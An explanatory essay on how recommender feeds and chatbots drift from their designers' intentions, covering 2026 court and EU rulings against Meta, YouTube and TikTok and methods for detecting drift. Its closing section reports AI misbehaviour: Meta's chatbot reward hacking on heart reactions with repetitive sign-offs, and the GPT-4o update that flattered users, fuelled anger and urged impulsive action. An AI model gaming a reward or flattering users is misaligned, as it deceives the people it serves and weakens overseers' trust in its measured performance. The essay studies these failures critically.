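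A second reply is that the owner may also want something else on reflection. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped rewarding anger, so it had apparently gained little from rewarding it. The New Mexico court papers contain a much worse example. In June 2019, Meta's own tests found that people who followed children's accounts received recommendations for similar accounts. According to an internal document, 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The recommender was matching people with their apparent interests, as its designers had built it to do. It is hard to imagine an executive endorsing that match, even if it increased engagement.

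An owner can know that a feed harms its users and keep running it unchanged for the revenue. The feed is then aligned with its owner and misaligned with its users. Calling it simply "aligned" or "misaligned" leaves out whose intentions it serves, and so hides which remedy could work. A better proxy helps everyone if the owner dislikes the results, as predicted survey answers did on Facebook Reels. But if the owner profits from them, better engineering may only make the feed worse for its users, and change has to come from competition, users leaving, or the law, for example through fines that change what the owner wants.

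Some of the people affected are neither owners nor users. Stray and colleagues mention navigation apps that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, whose residents may never have installed the app. They also describe a food donation service that let several parties set the standard together. Its drivers, donors, recipients and staff each built a model of their own preferences, and each model ranked the options for allocating deliveries. The service combined these rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option more points the higher it is ranked. Participants thought the result fair, and it distributed food more evenly. Somebody still had to decide who got a model, and that decision would be much harder for a feed that has billions of users and affects schools and elections.

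### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In 2026 courts and regulators had to decide what several feeds were for, or at least who was responsible for what they did. The main charge was that the companies had built their products to hold people's attention, knew or should have known the risks, and did too little about them. None of the courts or regulators relied on the idea that the feeds had drifted from what was intended.

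On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she became addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury therefore blamed the firms, based on what they had designed.

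Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent without intending to addict anyone. To award punitive damages in California, a jury must also find malice, oppression or fraud, but malice can include conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company could meet that standard while regarding addiction as an unwelcome by-product. The verdict is therefore weaker support for the claim that "they meant to addict children" than many headlines suggested.

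The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict on 9 June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. She also denied them a new trial. Both companies appealed in July, so the verdict is not final.

In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites testimony by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that recommenders rank items "based on goals that are set for the algorithm by the developers". The judge held that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers.

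The ruling thus attributes a purpose to the platforms and traces it back to the firm. The evidence was mostly internal:

- A 2020 presentation contained a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent.
- A 2018 report described autoplay, endless scroll and some notifications as "addictive-like".
- Researchers wrote in 2023 that the ranking of teenagers' feeds was "especially driven by engagement terms".

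Narayanan also testified that Meta could have optimised for other things. It could have asked users more often what they value, or measured value over the long run instead of in the very short experiments he found were common at the company. Reddy's test for an institution's purpose also depends on whether the institution had alternatives.

The ruling treats harm differently. Meta had argued that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions, but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution. In this comparison, engagement is the purpose and harm is a side effect, like the carbon dioxide from New York's buses in Alexander's example. A court can order the owner to clean up a side effect without proof that anybody wanted it. Meta's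 experts denied that research definitively shows that social media causes mental illness, but the judge found the evidence as a whole more persuasive.

A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) lists other measures, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, because competitors use them too and restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes the part of the order that grants no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms. The judge therefore identified the platforms' purpose and held Meta liable for its results, but did not change the ranking that serves that purpose. Meta said it would appeal. A separate New Mexico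 ruling, covered in Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, concerns what the company told the public about data privacy.

### Can a court separate design from content?

Both American cases depend on separating a platform's design from its content, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects companies from liability for what their users post. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), thinks the two can't be separated. He imagines an Instagram that keeps its infinite scroll and recommendations but shows only videos of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, he argues, so the content must cause the harm. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory".

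The thought experiment shows that design cannot cause the harm alone, but it does not show that content can. In the toy feed, a provocative item does lasting harm only if more of them follow, and the ranker chooses the order. This does not answer Masnick's worry about the law, however, because every forum and search engine also chooses an order.

### The European findings

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. The Commission can find that a platform has breached these duties without deciding what the platform's feed is for.

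On 10 July the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Act through the "addictive design" of Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It cites Meta's risk assessments and internal data, scientific research, and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction. The Commission attributes the problem to the design and the failure to deal with it to Meta. It wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", which assumes that the recommender is engagement-oriented now. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the legal basis contestable.

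The findings against TikTok, published on 6 November, come closest to attributing something to the algorithm itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. When someone keeps watching videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the Commission (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). The legal duties still fall on the company. The Commission faults TikTok for assessing the risk inadequately and for not taking effective measures against it (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026).

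Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. An official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and concluded that videos that seem harmless individually can do damage through repetition. If they are right, this is a real example of harm that depends on the sequence of videos.

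"Interprets" suggests that the feed optimises for people's interests but infers them wrongly from their viewing. It might instead optimise for viewing time and measure it correctly. These explanations predict different responses when a user taps "not interested". A feed that optimises for interest should treat the tap as strong evidence, while one that optimises for viewing time should respond only as far as the tap predicts less viewing. The Commission says that the tap stops working after a while. That fits the second explanation better, although the tap's effect would also fade in a feed that gives more weight to recent behaviour. Officials looked beyond the algorithm, telling journalists that they were "addressing a business model".

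Neither set of findings is final. Both companies may examine the evidence and reply, and TikTok disputes the findings against it. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine each company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

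### A mirror of users' interests

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that curating a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment. On 5 August, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the contested provisions while the case continues. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). A platform shows someone cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the person will watch them, not because its directors like cats. In his view, a platform expresses a value when it bars posts about self-harm, but not when it ranks posts by engagement.

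Davila was deciding whether a feed carries a message, and he based his answer on how predictive ranking works. The case is still undecided, and at this stage he had only to judge whether the companies were likely to win. His ruling does not contradict the one in New Mexico, because a firm can be determined to keep people watching without having an opinion about the content.

The comparison with a mirror is still misleading in two ways. A mirror does not change the face in front of it, but X's algorithmic feed led people to follow new accounts and changed some of their opinions. A feed also needs weights before it can reflect anything. Facebook's users were equally angry on the days before and after the company set the weight on their angry reactions to zero, but the feed showed them different posts. Staff made that cut because of what the reactions were promoting, so they were making a value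 judgement, and they carried it out entirely inside the ranking formula. The decision therefore does not fit neatly on either side of Davila's distinction between moderation and personalisation.

A federal appeals court had already taken the other side in 2024 on whether ranking is expression. It held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from certain claims over a dangerous "blackout challenge" video, because the algorithm's recommendations were the platform's own "expressive activity". New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cites that decision with approval. The companies have therefore lost under both views of ranking. They had also argued both, telling the Los Angeles court that the case encroached on protections for other people's posts and the California court that the selection was their own speech.

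## How drift is detected

Detecting drift requires at least two comparable measurements of the gap between what a feed promotes and what its designers intended it to promote. Platforms measure engagement constantly, but engagement can rise while a feed gets worse, as it did when bad news agitated users of version A of the toy feed.

### Why engagement cannot reveal its own failure

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose users have inconsistent preferences. It starts with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away.

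Each user in the model has two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The deliberate one, "system 2", decides whether to open the app, but it can decide to leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the person really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

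- v is the average value of an item to a user who still wants to be there.
- W is the value of what the user could have done in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item tempts system 1 into viewing another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The user then views another p/(1 − p) unwanted items, losing W on each. Adding the two phases together gives:

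items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 does not open the app at all. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, so that a wanted item brings a net gain of 1 and an unwanted item a loss of 1:

| Content | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
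| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 10 | 11 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

The platform's logs contain only the number of items viewed. If that number rises from 10 to 14, users may be getting 14 units of benefit from a session or only 6, and it is impossible to tell which from session lengths, however many are recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if staff can vary only moreishness, meaning how strongly the content tempts users to continue, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves users with no benefit. If moreishness increases further, users suddenly quit, although engagement had risen steadily until then.

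The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, so greed does not cause the problem. A browser plug-in that re-ranked posts by the user's past activity would have the same problem, even if its author had nothing to gain. Moreishness isn't always harmful. If the more tempting items are also more valuable, benefit and engagement can rise together for a while before benefit starts to fall.

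Other kinds of behaviour are more informative than session length. Since system 2 decides whether to open the app, longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest moreish content. This partly supports Instagram's practice of judging changes by the number of visits. But people sometimes see a platform's videos embedded on another site without having decided to visit, and a notification may also draw them in without that decision. Staff can also add suggested breaks to the feed, which give system 2 a chance to end the session. If a growing share of users leave at these breaks, system 1 was probably keeping more of them in the feed.

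### Inferring value from several signals

A platform records many kinds of behaviour, some of them better evidence of value than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) propose a way to estimate how strongly each behaviour indicates value. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and assume how one behaviour, the anchor, relates to it. For Twitter's notifications, the anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

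An anchor can be used to interpret other signals, such as clicks. As a simplified example, suppose users press the button on 10 per cent of the notifications they don't value and on none of the others. If they press it on 3 per cent of the notifications they clicked, then they didn't value 30 per cent of the clicked notifications (0.03 ÷ 0.10) and did value the other 70 per cent.

The calculation fails if people who click are more likely to press the button for some other reason. Milli and colleagues found that they were, probably because people open a notification to see what it is before deciding that they want fewer like it. When the model left out this connection, the estimated chance that a clicked notification was valuable was 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent assumed for notifications in general. With the connection included, the estimate was 65 per cent after a click, 77 per cent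 after watching a video and 93 per cent after a reply.

These percentages depend on the rough assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues compared the two groups to estimate how people behave towards notifications they don't value. They then checked that the results were sensible, for example that a retweet counted for more than a click. They recommend comparing such estimates with users' survey answers, but did not do so themselves.

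The method could help detect drift because staff can repeat it on new data. When Twitter started playing videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence that the user wanted it. A fixed weight on video views would not reflect this change, but a new estimate should show the probability falling from 77 per cent.

But the anchor can also lose its meaning. The European Commission says TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while. Users who notice this may stop pressing it, and a method anchored on the button would then give a higher estimate of how much they value their recommendations.

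### Asking users

Staff can check a ranking score more directly by regularly asking a random sample of users whether items they have just seen were worth their time, then comparing the answers for high-scoring and low-scoring items. Suppose users say yes for 70 per cent of high-scoring items at launch, but only 55 per cent a year later. If the figure for low-scoring items has stayed at 40 per cent, the score has become a worse guide to what users value. If both figures have fallen by 15 points, the score still distinguishes good items from bad ones as well as before, and staff should look for another cause, such as a decline in the quality of the items available.

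A survey is a weaker check once its answers influence the ranking. Meta adds predicted survey answers to the ranking of Facebook Reels, so a video can score highly because it has features that predict a good answer, even if those features don't make it any better. A second survey question whose answers are kept out of the training data would be a more independent check.

Small declines are hard to detect. Suppose staff want to know whether the share of satisfied users has fallen from 60 to 58 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5 per cent significance) and want an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall of this size (80 per cent power). The number of answers they need from each group is:

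n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.42) ÷ (0.60 − 0.58)² ≈ 9,500

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the last term is the square of the difference the staff hope to find. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall of one point instead of two would take about 38,000 answers per group. If only one user in fifty answers, even the two-point test would require asking 475,000 people in each group.

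The test needs far fewer answers if staff know which users the change affects. An overall fall of two points could come from a tenth of users, such as teenagers, whose satisfaction has dropped from 60 to 40 per cent while everyone else's has stayed the same. About 95 answers per group from those users would be enough to detect the drop. However, testing many types of user raises the risk of a false alarm with each additional test. A team that runs one such test every week should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

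### Before and after

Comparing this year's survey with last year's can give the wrong answer, however many people respond, because the two surveys may cover different people. Suppose a feed has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are satisfied. The feed gets worse and 100 of the satisfied users become dissatisfied, leaving 500 of each. Then 200 of the dissatisfied users quit. In the next survey, 500 of the remaining 800 users, or 62.5 per cent, are satisfied. Satisfaction seems to have risen from 60 per cent, although nobody is happier. Staff can avoid this error by surveying the people who were using the feed at the start again, including those who have left.

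Users who stay may also change their standards. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* recommends surveys that draw out people's considered preferences, but warns that exposure to an algorithm may reshape their values and sense of identity. If someone gives provocative posts low ratings at first and high ratings a year later, the posts may have improved or the person may have got used to them. Staff could ask newcomers to rate posts from both years to help separate these explanations.

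People also change their behaviour to influence the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses a model in which users sometimes refuse tempting items so that the algorithm will offer them something better later. For example, a listener might want calm music while working but also love a singer whose songs are distracting. Skipping that singer means giving up some enjoyment now, and is worthwhile only if the listener looks far enough ahead. If more listeners learned to do this, the singer's songs would get fewer plays, and staff might mistakenly conclude that people had lost interest in the singer.

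Shirali also finds that a small button that takes effort to press and brings no immediate reward makes it much easier for users to steer the algorithm. That effort may also make such a button a better anchor than a click for Milli and colleagues' method, since people have little reason to press it unless they mean it.

### Holdouts and replayed requests

Elections, wars and school holidays affect everyone's answers, so staff need a comparison group that experiences the same events. A holdout is one such group, made up of randomly chosen users whom staff keep on an older version for months or years while everyone else gets newer versions. It measures the combined effect of many changes, whereas an ordinary A/B test usually measures the effect of one. The combined effect can be smaller than the sum of the separate gains because some gains fade, as one did on Instagram within eight weeks.

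Staff must decide whether to keep retraining the holdout's prediction model. If they stop, its predictions become outdated and the old version looks worse than it was. If they retrain it on everybody's data, it learns from reactions that people may have developed under the new version. A holdout also deprives its members of improvements, which is a serious objection if those include protections against harm.

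Replay takes fewer resources and doesn't require keeping any users on an old version. Staff save a copy of the ranking model, later run current requests through it, and compare its orderings with those of the current model. Both models receive the same user histories and posts, so any difference must come from the models. But users never see the old model's orderings, so replay cannot show how they would have reacted to them.

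Two cases from the toy feed show what each method can miss. In both, every user is settled at launch, when the feed runs version A. In the first, staff keep version A while bad news agitates some users. In the second, staff move everyone except a holdout group to version B, which shows only provocative items.

| Method | Bad news, version A unchanged | Staff switch to version B |
|---|---|---|
| Regular surveys about the items shown | Ratings fall | Ratings fall |
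| Holdout kept on version A since launch | No difference | Holdout users get calm items, others provocative ones |
| Today's requests replayed through version A | No difference | No difference |
| Launch-day requests replayed through the current version | No difference | Version B picks different items |

Only the surveys detect the first kind of drift, because the other methods compare versions of the feed and the version has not changed. In the second case, replaying today's requests does not detect the drift. Version B has left its users agitated, and version A also shows provocative items to agitated users, so the two versions make the same choices for everyone now using B. Replaying requests saved from launch day reveals the difference because those requests come from settled users.

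A holdout that starts too late can also miss drift. Version A would keep already agitated users agitated, so version B would appear to have had no effect. Switching off X's algorithm may have had little effect on its long-standing users for a similar reason.

### Why holdouts underestimate the effect of creators

Even a holdout group that starts on time draws on the same pool of posts as everyone else, so its members see posts that creators wrote to suit the new version.

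Suppose 20 per cent of available posts are provocative. The old ranker shows provocative posts in proportion to the supply, and the new one shows twice as many. Over the next year, creators respond by raising the provocative share of the supply to 35 per cent:

| | Share of supply that is provocative | Seen by the holdout group | Seen by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the switch | 20% | 20% | 40% |
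| A year later | 35% | 35% | 70% |

A year after the switch, comparison with the holdout group suggests that the new ranker has raised people's exposure to provocative posts by 35 points. If creators changed only because of the ranker, the true rise is 50 points, from 20 to 70. The comparison misses 15 of those points because the holdout group's exposure also rose by 15. Replaying today's requests through the old ranker would give the same underestimate, because the old ranker would be choosing from today's posts.

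Comparing the holdout group with its own past would reveal the 15 points, but the supply might have changed for other reasons, such as an election. A company could instead keep an entire country or language community on the old version, so that most creators and their audiences use the same version. This reduces contamination, but there are too few countries for random assignment to even out the differences between them.

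### Tests from outside the company

Outsiders can rarely assign users to different versions of a feed, so they mostly compare what a feed shows in different circumstances. The most controlled method uses scripted test accounts. A researcher can create two accounts that behave identically except that one lingers on videos about dieting, and see how far their feeds diverge. Repeating the same script every month can also reveal a change in the feed, though not whether the change comes from the ranker or from new posts. The main weakness is that a script may behave unlike any real person, so its feed may be unusual too.

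Donated data come from real people who give researchers a copy of their browsing or viewing history. If the history goes back several years, researchers can study a period before anyone suspected a problem. But donors choose to take part, and their histories may omit posts they scrolled past and usually omit the alternatives the ranker rejected.

Browser extensions record the feed as it appears on the screen, and can rearrange it or show users questions about individual posts. They generally can't access a phone's apps, and some people will not install them. An extension can also stop working if the platform changes its page layout.

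Results are more convincing when methods with different weaknesses agree. A study that used eight scripted accounts found that Twitter's algorithm showed fewer links than a chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found the same with real users, whose algorithmic feeds averaged 0.11 links per tweet, compared with 0.40 in their chronological feeds.

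### Twitter compared with what its users say they want

That audit ran in February 2023 with 806 participants, all in the United States. Each installed an extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, shuffled together. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

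Because everyone rated tweets from both feeds, the researchers could compare each person's two sets of answers and needed far fewer people than the survey calculation above would suggest. The table gives the difference between the algorithmic feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
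| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also chose more partisan tweets, by 0.24 standard deviations. Tweets in which either political side attacked the other made up about 11.6 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 8.5 per cent of the chronological one. People felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, after reading the tweets it chose.

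Readers reported more happiness after seeing the algorithm's tweets, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because companies use A/B tests to find the versions that keep people coming back.

Participants in the audit hardly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked its political choices less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so a team that looked only at those experiments would have seen a clear success. This is the kind of gap Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts, although the audit did not test whether impulsive behaviour caused it.

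The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithmic feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. Ranking by stated preference may therefore give people more political content they already agree with.

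Whether this is an improvement depends on what the designers intended. The change would bring a feed closer to the goal of satisfying its users, but might take it further from the goal of exposing them to opposing views. The result also comes from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. With millions of posts to choose from, a platform might find polite ones from the other side that people would be glad to see. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and people saw no more from their own side than before.

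The audit also showed that Twitter's algorithm promoted Elon Musk's tweets far more than anyone else's. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his posts, which Musk denied. Comparing feeds can't show what caused the extra promotion, but it revealed the pattern without access to Twitter's code.

The study measured a gap at one moment, so it is not evidence of drift. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because people may write the kind of tweet that the algorithm promotes and follow accounts that it has shown them. The algorithm's long-run effects may therefore be larger than the audit found. Repeating the study every year would show whether the gap was growing, but the researchers fetched the chronological tweets through a programming interface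 of the kind that Twitter stopped offering free to academics in 2023.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

Outside research has become harder on other platforms as well. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts. In August 2026, Meta agreed to default time limits for teenagers, subject to court approval. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections like these work.

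Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms. They can apply directly to a platform for public data. For non-public data, they apply through national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators, which vet the researchers and their plans. The second route opened in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained any data. On 19 May, regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

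Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, on the obstacles to getting data. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, meet strict data security standards and show that they can't get the data another way. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. Most decisions fall to the Irish regulator, because most platforms are based in Ireland. Applicants also have to guess what non-public data exist, because the catalogues platforms must publish are still superficial.

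Researchers have asked for historical data and for records of the platforms' own A/B tests. These could show which versions staff rejected, which metrics they used and whether survey ratings fell as engagement rose. The European Commission obtained internal data for its case against TikTok using investigative powers that researchers lack. Researchers can request data only to study "systemic risks". *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists harm to elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being among these risks. To study a gradual decline in how much people value their feeds, researchers would probably have to link it to one of them.

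According to Peers, the Act also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling. Auditors can compare the main feed with this baseline each year, although creators' adaptation to the main feed will affect the baseline too.

Platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and pay for independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand, and have helped build a tool for searching them across companies and years. The companies write the risk assessments themselves, so readers can follow what a platform reports from year to year but cannot recalculate its figures without the underlying data.

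## Language models trained on users' reactions

A platform that measures only engagement may not notice its feed getting worse, and companies that retrain chatbots on users' reactions have the same problem. A user may press thumbs-up because a reply was helpful or because it was flattering, and the logs record the same thumbs-up either way.

### From a conversation to a new model

Companies retrain language models on live reactions in a cycle:

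1. Users talk to the current model, and the company records the conversations.
2. Some users rate replies. Others reveal what they think by what they do next, for example by keeping or deleting code that the model wrote.
3. Engineers convert these reactions into a reward for each reply. Most replies get no reaction, so engineers often train a second model to predict how users would have reacted.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make replies with high rewards more likely.
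5. Staff compare the new model with the old one in an A/B test and decide whether to launch it.

This cycle differs from the one behind X's feed, where training only improves forecasts. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's policy itself, so any style of reply that earns a high reward becomes more common. Staff can't look up the resulting habits the way they can look up the weight they put on each reward.

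*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained a model to predict hearts and added its output to existing rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). In an A/B test, a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts raised the rate of real ones by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent. Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so even the larger increase means roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

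The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Stronger optimisation also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Saying goodbye may have attracted hearts because people often give one as they end a conversation. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task.

The prediction model worked well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. The weakness was the proxy, because hearts do not measure how useful a reply is. Han and colleagues accept that the score mainly captures positive tone and recommend using it only alongside other checks.

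### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

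The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.30 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.12 to the flattering reply's total. The honest reply still leads by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06 and training starts to favour flattery, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

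Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The company launched the model because it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

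By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

### Where the unintended objective entered

The reward based on ratings is the most likely source of any unintended objective, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. But neither account compares versions trained with and without that reward, so how much it contributed is unknown.

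The A/B test failed to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. If training has made replies more flattering and users like flattery, such a test will favour the new model. It cannot show whether users' approval is still a good proxy for helpfulness. Staff overruled the testers, who had offered a more independent check.

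OpenAI's intentions are easier to establish than Facebook's were. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update even though it had tested well. OpenAI also thanked people who had spoken up, so complaints may have influenced the decision. The April version was misaligned with the Model Spec from its first day. ChatGPT as a service drifted when the update replaced a more balanced model with a worse one.

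It is less clear that the model had approval as a goal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. The evidence from April supports the weaker claim that training had made agreeable replies more likely. Users would see the same flattery whether the model had a fixed habit of praising people or searched for whatever reply would please them most. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing whether the flattery stops when a user plainly dislikes praise.

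In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help if people tire of flattery. But a longer period also gives the model more time to change its users, as in the toy feed's two-week test, and someone who comes to depend on praise may stay satisfied for months.

In the second account, OpenAI said staff can now block a launch because of problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looks good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These rules add a check that does not depend on how much users like the model.

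### Coding assistants retrained within hours

Research on learning from users often relies on a fixed set of past conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used such a set, and argued that continually updating a deployed model would bring major gains. Cursor, which makes a code editor, already updates its models this way.

Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

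0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model receives the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above one in four. The designers chose that threshold because unwanted suggestions distract people.

The training method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so each update makes the old data less useful. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, they would have accepted about as many suggestions as before from the same number of requests, while seeing fewer bad ones.

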